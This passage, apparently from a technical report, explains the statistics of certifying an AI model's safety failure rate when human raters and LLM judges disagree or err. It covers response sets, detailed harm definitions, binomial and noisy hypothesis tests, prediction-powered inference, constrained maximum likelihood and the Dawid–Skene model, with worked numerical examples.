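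In the 100-response example, this could raise the failure rate from 6% to 10%. At a cutoff of one half, the four responses that 30% of raters flagged were not failures. If each had the first population's response sets, half of the raters would accept "unsafe" as a reasonable label, and all four would count as failures. Setting errors aside, at least as many raters accept "unsafe" as choose it when forced to pick one label. At the same cutoff, a certificate based on forced choices can therefore understate the response-set failure rate but not overstate it.

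The higher rate isn't necessarily the correct one, since 80% of raters in the same population would accept "safe" as a reasonable label. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count someone who accepts both answers as an objector. Response sets show how many such people there are.

The model also assumes that, for a given response and stable set, every rater is equally likely to make a mistake, and that raters with the same set choose from it in the same way. A careless rater breaks the first assumption. The second fails if, when in doubt, one rater ticks "unsafe" and another ticks "safe". Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about errors is a simplification and that other researchers have modelled errors separately for each rater.

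### The experiment on choosing a judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed the framework to test LLM judges. An evaluator usually picks the judge that agrees most often with people's forced-choice labels. But suppose a judge and human raters would both accept either label for a comment, and when forced to choose, the judge tends to pick "toxic" while people tend to pick "not toxic". The judge will score poorly despite accepting the same labels as people. A judge that accepts quite different labels might score better because its forced choices happen to match people's.

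In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on 11 existing rating tasks. Judges selected in the standard way performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one of their examples, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, but the standard method ranked it fourth. The 31% is the largest loss they report, so the usual cost of choosing the standard way may be much smaller. (The first version of the paper gave a maximum of 34%, from five models on a single toxicity dataset.)

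The human response sets in these comparisons are partly guesswork, because most existing datasets contain only forced-choice labels. The researchers' software reconstructs the sets using a parameter, β. In the toxicity task, β is the probability that someone who did not tick "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. The result can depend heavily on this value. In the first version, one judge matched 6% of the human decisions when β was 0 and all of them when β was 0.4, even though the human labels were the same.

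The researchers say that about 100 paired ratings, in which people give both a forced choice and a response set, are enough to reconstruct the distribution "with reasonable fidelity". This takes less work than most labelling projects and replaces a guess with a measurement. The reconstruction may still not be accurate enough for a certificate, since a small error in β can move many borderline responses across the cutoff.

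Choosing a judge is also easier than certifying a model. Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary rater errors had little effect on which judge ranked best, because all the judges are scored against the same flawed human labels. A certificate compares one model's failure rate with a fixed threshold, so errors that would cancel out between judges stay in the result. Guerdan and colleagues also note in their documentation that the quality of human ratings remains important for measuring absolute performance.

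### How far a precise definition can go

Some researchers would object that this gives disagreement too much weight. If two people disagree about whether a response is harassment, perhaps nobody has defined harassment properly, and the solution is to write a better definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026) make this case in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work at Cisco, which is adopting the approach for its AI security products. In a post about the paper, "Single-Source Safety Definitions", Cisco contrasts descriptive labelling, which treats differences between raters as information, with its own prescriptive method, in which the rules should be so detailed that different readers reach the same answer.

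Each category of harm has its own document, which Berlin and Swanda call a constitution. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. A constitution lists the elements that must be present and includes a decision procedure, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. People can't keep all this in mind while labelling, so a language model rereads the document for every conversation. Berlin and Swanda also run models from different companies on the same conversations. When these models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and proposes an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

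Berlin and Swanda compared human annotators with three leading models. Both groups used the same constitutions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, by whether the user intended harm. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
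| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The models were much more consistent on nonviolent crime, but the difference on harassment amounts to about two conversations. The human annotators had the full document and still split on three in ten conversations about nonviolent crime, which weakens the claim that precise definitions remove human disagreement. Berlin and Swanda attribute many of the differences between people's and models' labels to annotators who filed a conversation under a related category, or who reacted to harmful-sounding words without following the decision procedure. Better training might help with both. The comparison includes no people working from a short definition, so it can't show how much the long one improved human agreement.

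The models did become more consistent with longer definitions. Berlin and Swanda measured how often other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. With one-paragraph definitions, the rates ranged from about 2 to 66 per 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and the category. With constitutions, they fell below 3 per 1,000 for the stronger models. The largest improvement was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini's labels of harassing intent. For Gemini 3.1's labels of hateful content, the rate fell only from 2.5 to 1.7, a change well within the margin of error.

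Part of the improvement may come from the models flagging fewer conversations. The constitutions exclude several kinds of conversation that the short definitions caught, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI. Some categories were left with few positive cases, with only 16 for harassment in the smallest group, and two models that rarely flag anything will agree on most conversations. Models can also agree because they learned the same habits in training. Berlin and Swanda compare models from different companies for this reason, but acknowledge that this may not be enough.

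The constitutions did not settle every case either. The three leading models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different rules from the same document to support their answers, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Common examples were role-play involving real people, and slurs in conversations that might count as educational. Guerdan and colleagues agree that better definitions and more context reduce the problem, but say that it is often difficult to eliminate for subjective properties.

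Berlin and Swanda make a good case that not every split between raters is a clash of values. If 30% of raters flag a response because the rule is unclear, the evaluator should usually clarify the rule before choosing a cutoff. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes finding such cases by fitting a simple, readable model to each rater's labels. Comparing these models can show where raters interpret the same instructions differently. Feng and colleagues' test requires the assumption that every response has one right label, which is much more reasonable once the rule is clear enough.

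### Somebody has to choose the definition

Two raters can follow a precise definition to label the politician joke, but someone first has to decide how that definition should treat jokes. In Cisco's workflow, a human expert decides what each category should mean and delegates the rest to AI. When Berlin and Swanda merged Cisco's documents on harassment, they found contradictions over questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the contradictions and recorded a ruling. A labeller who disagreed with the ruling would have to follow it, but would have no reason to change their mind about what harassment is.

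The choice of definition can affect labels much more than rater error does. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category: four published ones, their own paragraph and the full constitution. For nonviolent crime, labels based on definitions from different sources differed on 21% to 59% of conversations. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use, but thresholds for ordinary use are also much lower.

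A definition must also specify what the label applies to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out that many safety datasets give one label to a user's prompt and the model's response together. Berlin and Swanda use two labels, one for the user's intent and one for harmful content anywhere in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but there may be no harmful content. A certificate based on intent would count this refusal as a failure. The content label is more suitable for a certificate, but it can also count harmful text that the user pasted in, so the evaluator would still have to restrict it to the model's output.

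One way to avoid leaving the choice to the developer is to take the rules from a public authority. *BabelSafe* uses language models to extract safety rules from regulatory sources in different languages, and legal professionals and researchers in AI regulation found that the extracted rules closely reflected those sources. Across five repeated extractions in each of five languages, 98.6% of the rules stayed the same on average. Yet the benchmark's human annotators, who applied such rules to individual prompts and responses, often disagreed with its labels. A regulator's rule has more authority than a company's, but applying it to a particular response still takes judgement, and people make mistakes.

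## How errors in the human labels mislead a certificate

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a definition that gives every response one correct label, such as the verdict of an adjudication panel. A panel is too slow to review thousands of responses, so ordinary raters label them, and the evaluator runs the binomial test on the raters' labels. These labels sometimes differ from the verdict the panel would have given. The test then measures how often raters flag the model's responses, which may differ from how often the model fails.

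### The rate that the labels measure

A response is unsafe with probability θ, and a rater catches an unsafe response with probability TPR. It is safe with probability 1 − θ, and a rater flags a safe response by mistake with probability FPR. The share of all responses that raters flag is therefore

observed rate = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)

Feng and colleagues derive this formula for an LLM judge, but it holds for any labeller. The table applies it to two models with a threshold of 5%.

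| | Model that fails too often | Model that is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate θ | 6% | 1% |
| Raters' TPR and FPR | 0.7 and 0.005 | 0.9 and 0.05 |
| Correct flags, as a share of all responses | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all responses | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Observed rate | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| What the observed rate suggests | certify | do not certify |

Both suggestions are wrong. In the left column, raters miss failures that make up 1.8% of all responses, and they raise too few false alarms to offset them. In the right column, they miss almost no failures but wrongly flag one safe response in 20. Because nearly all responses are safe, these false alarms outnumber the missed failures. The observed rate equals the failure rate only if missed failures and false alarms are equal in number.

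When failures are rare, a small FPR therefore distorts the measured failure rate more than a much larger share of missed failures does. Raters with an FPR of 5% would flag about 5% of the responses of a model that never fails, so even that model could pass a 5% threshold only by luck. Real raters may well be this inaccurate. Two workers on the BeaverTails dataset gave the same safety label about 82% of the time. If the workers made independent mistakes, equally often on safe and unsafe answers, each would have been wrong about 10% of the time.

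The formula also applies when raters disagree without anyone being careless. In the earlier example of 100 responses, a failure was a response that a majority of the population would flag, and the failure rate was 6%. A single randomly chosen rater flags those six responses about 72% of the time and the other 94 about 1.3% of the time. If one rater's label is used to estimate the majority's verdict, it therefore has a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.013, which gives an observed rate of 5.5%. This rate equals the mean share of the population that would flag a response in that example, so an evaluator who defines the failure rate as that mean share has no label error to correct.

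### Why more responses make the mistake more certain

Labelling more responses reduces random variation, so the measured rate gets closer to the observed rate. If the observed rate is on the wrong side of the threshold, a larger sample makes the wrong decision more likely. The next table shows the results of the exact binomial test for the same two models, with α and ζ both at 5%.

| Labelled responses | Flags allowed | Chance of certifying the 6% model | Chance of certifying the 1% model |
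|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 44% | almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 4,886 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

With correct labels, the chance of certifying the 6% model would be 1.5% after 100 responses and about 0.1% after 1,000. With these raters, the chance instead approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. A confidence interval would not reveal the error either. After 100,000 responses, a 95% interval would run from about 4.5% to 4.8%, which looks like a precise measurement of a safe model.

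The binomial test works correctly, since the observed rate is below 5%. Its permitted error, ζ, covers only chance in which responses and labels were sampled, not raters who are wrong in the same direction on average.

### When a majority vote removes errors

One remedy is to have three people label each response and take the majority. Suppose each rater has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 0.9, and the three make mistakes independently. The majority flags a safe response only if at least two raters are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same arithmetic gives the majority a TPR of 0.97. The observed rate for the model with a true rate of 1% falls from 5.9% to 1.7%, and the model can pass.

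This calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among responses with the same true label, one rater's error does not make another's more or less likely. The assumption fails if raters are more likely to wrongly flag some safe responses than others. For example, many raters will wrongly flag a response that quotes a slur to condemn it, but almost none will flag a soup recipe. In each row of the next table, a single rater has an overall FPR of 5%, but the false alarms fall on a different share of the safe responses.

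| Safe responses that tempt raters | Chance that a rater flags each one | FPR of one rater | FPR of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 6.25% | 80% | 5% | 5.6% |

In the third row, raters often disagree about the tempting responses, so the labels look noisy, but the majority vote removes none of the error. In the last row, the vote increases the error. Adding raters would not help in either case. With a very large panel, the majority would flag about half of the tempting responses in the third row and all of them in the last.

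Voting can also lower the TPR. In the example of bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, only one rater in five knew that the mixture was dangerous. If that were typical of a model's failures, a single rater would have a TPR of 0.2, and a majority vote of three raters would have one of about 0.1, even if their errors were independent. Voting helps only when most raters tend to be right about each response. Real raters probably share some of their errors, as the majority votes in BabelSafe suggested.

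### A test that corrects for an LLM judge

An evaluator who knew a labeller's TPR and FPR could account for the labeller's errors. Feng and colleagues do this for an LLM judge, assuming the human labels are correct. Their noisy hypothesis test has four steps.

1. The judge labels the small sample that people have already labelled, and the evaluator estimates its TPR and FPR by comparing the two sets of labels.
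2. The evaluator works out how often the judge would flag responses from a model exactly at the threshold. This shifted threshold is α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α, the observed-rate formula with α in place of θ. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, a failure rate below α always produces a flag rate below α′.
3. The evaluator lowers α′ to allow for chance, which gives a critical value c.
4. The judge labels the large sample, and the evaluator certifies the model if the share of flags is below c.

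The formula for the critical value is

c = α′ + z·√( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

Here n_J is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled sample. When ζ is 5%, z is −1.645. The three terms under the square root measure the uncertainty in the judge's flag rate, its TPR and its FPR. Feng and colleagues call the last two terms the variance correction. Without them, the evaluator would treat the estimated TPR and FPR as exact.

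For example, suppose the threshold is 10%. People have labelled 50 responses unsafe and 450 safe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. The judge then labels 10,000 more responses. The shifted threshold is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.135. The terms under the square root are 0.000012, 0.000018 and 0.000086, which add up to about 0.000115, so the square root is 0.0107. The critical value is 0.135 − 1.645 × 0.0107, or about 0.117. The evaluator certifies the model if the judge flags at most 1,173 of the 10,000 responses.

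A judge with these error rates would flag about 11.7% of the responses from a model that fails 7.9% of the time. Such a model has a roughly even chance of passing, and safer models have a better chance. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false positive rate, so even unlimited judge labels would raise the failure rate that gives an even chance only from 7.9% to 8.0%. Doubling the human-labelled sample would raise it to 8.5%.

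### How good the judge has to be

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and run an ordinary test on the 500 human labels. By the normal approximation, a model with a 7.8% failure rate would then have an even chance of passing, so the 10,000 machine labels add almost nothing.

Feng and colleagues give a condition for when the judge helps. With large samples, the noisy test misses fewer safe models than the human labels alone if and only if

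(TPR − FPR)² > [ α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

A perfect judge always satisfies this condition, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The judge in the example barely satisfies it when the model's failure rate is 8% (0.723 against 0.721), and does not satisfy it when the rate is 7%. At a failure rate of 5%, the judge's FPR would have to drop from 5% to about 2.2% to satisfy it.

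The condition becomes harder to meet as the model's failure rate falls further below the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the model fails 1% of the time, a judge that never raises a false alarm still needs a TPR above 96%. Very safe models pass both tests easily if there are enough human labels, but an evaluator can pay for thousands of judge labels and end up with a weaker test.

This can happen because the noisy test uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. It discards the most direct evidence in the human-labelled sample, which is the number of unsafe responses.

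### What the guarantee covers when failures are rare

Theorem 5.1, the formal result, bounds the chance of false certification by ζ plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀. This is weaker than the "finite-sample Type-I error control" claimed in the paper's abstract, which would mean that the chance is at most ζ at any sample size. In the example above, the three fractions add up to about 0.2. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies them, so it doesn't establish a limit of 5% for that test or for any other particular sample.

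The remainder comes from approximating the estimates with a normal distribution, and it can matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model is exactly at a 5% threshold and people have labelled 100 of its responses, the sample size in Feng and colleagues' illustration, and found five unsafe. The judge never raises a false alarm, but its true TPR is only 0.8, so it catches all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The estimated TPR is then 1, and the term for its uncertainty, TPR(1 − TPR), is zero. With 10,000 judge labels, the judge flags about 4% of the responses, which is below the critical value of 4.6%, so the evaluator certifies the model. The chance of false certification is therefore about 33%, although the evaluator set it at 5%.

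Here the variance correction drops to zero when the evidence about the TPR is weakest. The exact bounds that Feng and colleagues suggest for rare failures would account for this. After five catches out of five, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the TPR is only 55%.

A similar problem is that the theorem is stated for any given human-labelled sample, but its proof averages over the estimates of TPR and FPR, which would be fixed if the sample were fixed. The 5% is therefore best read as an approximate average over many evaluations, each with newly drawn human labels. An evaluator with an unlucky human-labelled sample may be almost certain to certify a bad model, as in the 33% of cases above.

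In one of the paper's examples, a small language model classified tweets as hate speech or not, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. Its true error rate was 41%, well above the 30% threshold. In an unlucky human-labelled sample of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all eight errors but also nine of the 17 correct answers, for an estimated FPR of 53%. That raised the shifted threshold to 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the large sample, still below that, so the test certified the classifier.

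The judge flagged 45% of the answers, but a judge with an FPR of 53% and a TPR of 100% would flag at least 53% of any classifier's answers, however accurate the classifier. The two estimated rates therefore could not both have been close to the truth. The procedure doesn't check for this, but an evaluator can easily add a check by refusing to certify when the overall flag rate is well below the estimated FPR.

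### Results on Jigsaw, Hate Speech and SafeRLHF

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels and three existing datasets, repeating each test 1,000 times with new samples. For two of the datasets, Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech (tweets), the failures were classification errors rather than unsafe responses by a language model. Small Qwen and Llama models classified each text, and the failure rate was the share of classifications that differed from the dataset's label. The judge's task was to spot the misclassified texts.

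SafeRLHF is closer to a safety evaluation. Its responses come from Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023, and a failure is a response labeled unsafe in the dataset. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judged the responses.

The results broadly followed the theory on all three datasets. False certifications stayed at about the permitted 5%. When the judge was accurate, the noisy test missed far fewer safe models than a test using the human labels alone, but it lost this advantage when the judge was poor. An "oracle" version, given the judge's exact true and false positive rates, did better than any practical method.

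These experiments support the method in the settings they cover, but most of those settings are far from a typical safety threshold. The simulations used a threshold of 25%, and the classifier in the worked examples was wrong 41% of the time. At such rates, even a small human-labelled sample contains plenty of failures to estimate the TPR. A test that stays within its error limit under these conditions could still exceed it at a threshold of 1% or 5%.

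On Jigsaw, the researchers also combined two judges with different prompts, and counted a failure only when both said the classifier was wrong. They report a higher TPR and a lower FPR than with single prompts. The lower FPR is expected, but the higher TPR is puzzling, because requiring two judges to agree can't catch more failures than either catches alone. The single-prompt judges probably differed from the pair in some other way.

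An evaluator who compares several judges should choose among them using human labels separate from those used to estimate the chosen judge's TPR and FPR. Feng and colleagues point out that using the same sample for both raises the risk of false certification, because the judge that looks best on that sample is likely to have benefited from chance.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also combines a few human labels with many machine labels, but doesn't require estimates of TPR and FPR. In the version that Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use to compare machine translation systems, the judge's labels serve only to adjust the human result. For a failure rate, the estimate is

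human rate on the small sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose people flag 8% of 500 responses. The judge flags 13% of the same 500 and 12% of a further 10,000. By the judge's standard, the small sample had a slightly higher failure rate than the large one. If λ is 1, the evaluator subtracts this difference of one percentage point from the human rate of 8% and estimates a failure rate of 7%.

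The judge may flag far too many or too few responses, but it does so on both samples, and the bias cancels on average. So for any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased for the rate at which people would flag responses, no matter how bad the judge is. A bad judge can still add noise, which the evaluator controls by choosing λ, and setting λ to zero removes the judge from the estimate.

With the best λ and a very large machine-labelled sample, the method saves a share of human labels about equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Gao and colleagues derive this for comparisons between two translation systems, and the same algebra applies to a failure rate. Because the correlation is squared, a judge whose scores correlate negatively with the human ones can also save labels. The table gives the saving for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05.

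| Failure rate | Squared correlation with human labels | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 56% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 41% |
| 1% | 0.13 | 13% |

The same judge becomes much less useful as failures become rarer, because false alarms make up a growing share of its flags. The choice of λ also matters more. In the bottom row, the best value is about 0.15. The original form of PPI sets λ to 1, which would make the variance nearly five times what the human labels alone would give.

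Feng and colleagues turn PPI into a test that certifies the model if the estimate is far enough below α, again using a normal approximation. In their experiments, this test usually missed fewer safe models than their own noisy test. The table compares the methods on the worked example with a 10% threshold, showing the failure rate at which a model has an even chance of being certified under each.

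| Method | Labels | Failure rate with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 500 human | 7.8% |
| Noisy hypothesis test | 500 human, 10,000 judge | 7.9% |
| PPI with the best λ | 500 human, 10,000 judge | 8.5% |
| Judge's TPR and FPR known exactly | 10,000 judge | 9.3% |

PPI does better because it keeps the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge to refine it. On these figures, switching from the noisy test to PPI helps about as much as doubling the number of human labels. Feng and colleagues defend their test by arguing that its TPR and FPR show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Knowing this is useful for improving or replacing a judge, but an evaluator can calculate both rates from the same labels and still use PPI for the decision.

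### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also uses the judge's TPR and FPR, but makes fuller use of the data by estimating them together with the failure rate. Several of these researchers also worked on the noisy hypothesis test.

Each response in the human-labelled sample falls into one of four groups, whose probabilities follow from the definitions:

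- both the human and the judge flag it: θ·TPR
- only the human flags it: θ·(1 − TPR)
- only the judge flags it: (1 − θ)·FPR
- neither flags it: (1 − θ)·(1 − FPR)

The maximum likelihood estimate is the combination of θ, TPR and FPR that makes the observed counts most probable, including the number of responses the judge flags in the large sample. With large samples, it is about as precise as PPI with the best λ.

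Shen and colleagues improve on it by considering only values of TPR and FPR that fall within a 75% credible interval, which they calculate for each rate from the human-labelled sample. If the judge caught 45 of 50 unsafe responses, for example, they would consider only TPRs between about 0.83 and 0.93. The intervals narrow as the number of human labels grows.

The method accepts some bias in return for less random variation. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which the evaluator assumes fixed values for the TPR and FPR. If those values are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects. When failures are rare, errors in the FPR cause more bias than errors in the TPR, for the same reason that false alarms distort the observed rate. At a failure rate of 1%, a small error in the FPR causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the TPR.

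In tests on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the constraints reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. A stratified version did better. It divides the responses into three groups by how confident the judge is, estimates separate error rates for each group, and assigns more human labels to the groups where the judge is less certain. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best competitor's, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. An unbiased method would need about 10% more human labels to reduce its mean squared error by 9%, and about 43% more to reduce it by 30%.

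Shen and colleagues give results about estimates, but they don't provide a test with a limit on false certification. A biased estimate is risky for certification. If it is slightly too low on average but varies little, it can have a small squared error and still repeatedly place a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Shen and colleagues also use the same human labels both to set the intervals and to fit the model, which their theory doesn't cover.

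### What all three methods measure

The three methods use the judge differently, but each treats the human label as the truth. In the noisy test, the judge's TPR is the share of human-flagged responses that the judge also flags. PPI gives an unbiased estimate of the average human label. Shen and colleagues describe the human label as the output of an oracle. With enough data, the estimates from all three therefore converge to the rate at which people flag responses.

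For the 6% model at the start of this section, that rate is 4.7%. An evaluator could add any number of human labels of the same quality and millions of labels from any judge, and all three methods would still converge to 4.7%, which would support a certificate at the 5% threshold. The methods correct the judge's errors relative to the raters' labels, but not the errors in those labels.

They can even introduce errors that the judge didn't make. Suppose the failure rate is 10% and human raters have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. On average, 1,000 responses divide as follows:

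| | Human flags it | Human does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 truly unsafe responses | 90 | 10 |
| 900 truly safe responses | 45 | 855 |

A perfect judge flags exactly the 100 unsafe responses, but errors in the human labels make it look imperfect when the evaluator compares the two. The labels mark 135 responses as unsafe, and the judge flags only 90 of those, so its TPR appears to be 90/135, or 0.67. It also flags ten of the 865 responses that people labeled safe, so its FPR appears to be 1.2%.

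If the threshold is 12%, the model should be certified, and the perfect judge's flag rate of 10% would support that. But the noisy test lowers the threshold to 0.012 + 0.655 × 0.12, or about 9.0%, so the model fails. In effect, the evaluator has adjusted an accurate rate of 10% to the human rate of 13.5%.

A perfect judge looks even worse when failures are rare. With the same raters, its apparent TPR is 0.49 at a failure rate of 5% and only 0.15 at 1%, because most of the responses that people flag at these rates are false alarms. An evaluator who saw a TPR of 0.15 would probably discard the judge.

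### Why shared errors make a judge look better

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the human raters can look better than a perfect judge. The next table compares three judges under the same conditions as the perfect-judge example. Two of them are exactly as accurate as the human raters.

| Judge | True TPR and FPR | Apparent TPR and FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.012 |
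| As accurate as people, with unrelated mistakes | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.62 and 0.060 |
| As accurate as people, with the same mistakes | 0.90 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0 |

An evaluator who picks the judge that best matches the human labels would choose the one in the bottom row. Real judges won't copy people's errors perfectly, but any overlap between their errors and people's raises the apparent TPR and lowers the apparent FPR.

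The judge and the human raters probably make some of the same errors. A judge that relies heavily on a response's opening would miss the same failures as a hurried rater who reads only the refusal at the top. Developers may also have trained the judge on human safety labels, from which it could learn the raters' mistakes. Where people labelled responses jointly with an AI model, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar model used as a judge might share that model's errors.

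The three methods settle on the human rate of 13.5% whichever judge the evaluator uses, but shared errors make that result look more trustworthy. For the judge in the bottom row, the noisy test's allowances for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR fall to zero, and PPI treats each machine label as being as good as a human one. The evaluator gets a narrower margin of error around the same wrong number, and the judge appears flawless.

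Adjudicating only the responses on which the judge and raters disagree would miss every error they share, so the evaluator also needs to adjudicate a random sample of the responses that both passed. That sample may need to be large. In the example of the 6% model, raters miss 30% of the failures. If the judge makes the same mistakes, about 1.9% of the responses that both pass are unsafe, and adjudicators would have to review almost 160 of the passed responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe response.

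## Models with one hidden true label per response

Methods that use human labels to correct an LLM judge carry over any mistakes in those labels. An evaluator can instead treat all labels as fallible, whether they come from people or machines, and estimate the labellers' error rates from how often the labellers agree. The evaluator then doesn't need the correct answers, even for a small sample, but has to assume a lot about how labellers make mistakes.

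In this section's models, each response has one correct label, such as a physical fact or the verdict an adjudication panel would reach. Disputes between groups of raters with different standards require other models.

### The Dawid–Skene model

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) traces the best-known model of this type to Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 as a way to combine several doctors' diagnoses of the same patients.

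When the model is applied to safety labels, each response is unsafe with probability θ, the failure rate (also called the prevalence). Each rater has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each possible true label. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a rater's TPR and FPR determine the whole matrix. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that the raters' labels are independent given the true label, so the evaluator can multiply their probabilities.

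Suppose that the failure rate is 10% and that three raters each have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05. Two of them flag a response and the third does not. The probability of this happening is

- with an unsafe response: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128
- with a safe response: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021

The response is therefore unsafe with probability 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0021), or 0.86. Each flag multiplies the odds that the response is unsafe by 16 (0.8/0.05), and each "safe" label divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.2).

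| Flags out of three | Share of all responses | Probability of being unsafe | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.998 | unsafe |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.86 | unsafe |
| 1 | 13.1% | 0.07 | safe |
| 0 | 77.2% | 0.001 | safe |

A majority vote counts a response with two flags as certainly unsafe and a response with one flag as certainly safe. The errors from these two simplifications nearly cancel at this failure rate, where the majority vote labels 9.6% of responses unsafe and the model's probabilities average 10%. If the failure rate were 1%, a response with two flags would be unsafe with probability only 0.35, because pairs of false alarms would outnumber pairs of correct flags. The majority vote would then give a failure rate of 1.6%, while the model's probabilities would still average 1%.

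The model also gives more weight to better raters. Suppose a specialist has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01, and two other raters each have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2. If the failure rate is 10% and only the specialist flags a response, the response is unsafe with probability 0.73, though a majority vote would pass it.

### Estimating the error rates

In practice the evaluator knows neither the failure rate nor the raters' error rates. The usual approach is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable. For one response, the probability of its labels is the sum of two products like those above:

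θ × (product of the raters' probabilities if unsafe) + (1 − θ) × (product of the raters' probabilities if safe)

The likelihood is this sum multiplied over all responses. There is no general formula for its maximum, but it would be easy to find if the true labels were known. Expectation-maximization (EM) exploits this by alternating between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, the evaluator uses the current values of θ, TPR and FPR to calculate wᵢ, the probability that response i is unsafe.
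2. In the maximization step, the evaluator re-estimates the values, counting response i as wᵢ of an unsafe response and 1 − wᵢ of a safe one. The new θ is the average of wᵢ. A rater's new TPR is the sum of wᵢ over the responses they flagged, divided by the sum over all the responses they labelled. Replacing wᵢ with 1 − wᵢ gives the FPR.

A majority vote is a convenient starting point for EM. If the responses divide exactly as in the table, the vote gives a failure rate of 9.6%, a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.048. One round of EM changes these to 9.5%, 0.82 and 0.052, and further rounds bring them to the true values of 10%, 0.80 and 0.05. No round can lower the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, so it is worth running from several starting points.

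### How many raters the model needs

Two raters aren't enough to determine the model's five unknowns, which are the failure rate and each rater's TPR and FPR. The two raters' labels for a response can form four patterns (both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does). The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, which leaves only three free numbers.

For example, suppose two raters each flag 10% of responses and both flag 5%. The model fits these figures perfectly with a failure rate of 20%, a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0, or with a failure rate of 4.7%, a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 5.6%. Any failure rate between these two is also possible, and labelling more responses would not narrow the range.

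A third rater of the same quality would distinguish the two cases, because all three raters would flag 2.5% of responses in the first and 4.7% in the second. In general, three raters produce eight possible label patterns and therefore seven free frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives the conditions under which the frequencies determine the unknowns. The raters must be conditionally independent, there must be both safe and unsafe responses, and each rater's labels must carry some information about the truth.

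Even then, the evaluator can't tell from the labels which of the two classes contains the failures. A failure rate of 10% with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 fits the labels exactly as well as a failure rate of 90% with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.8. Egami and Shin resolve this by assuming that at least one chosen labeller has a higher TPR than FPR, which is rarely controversial.

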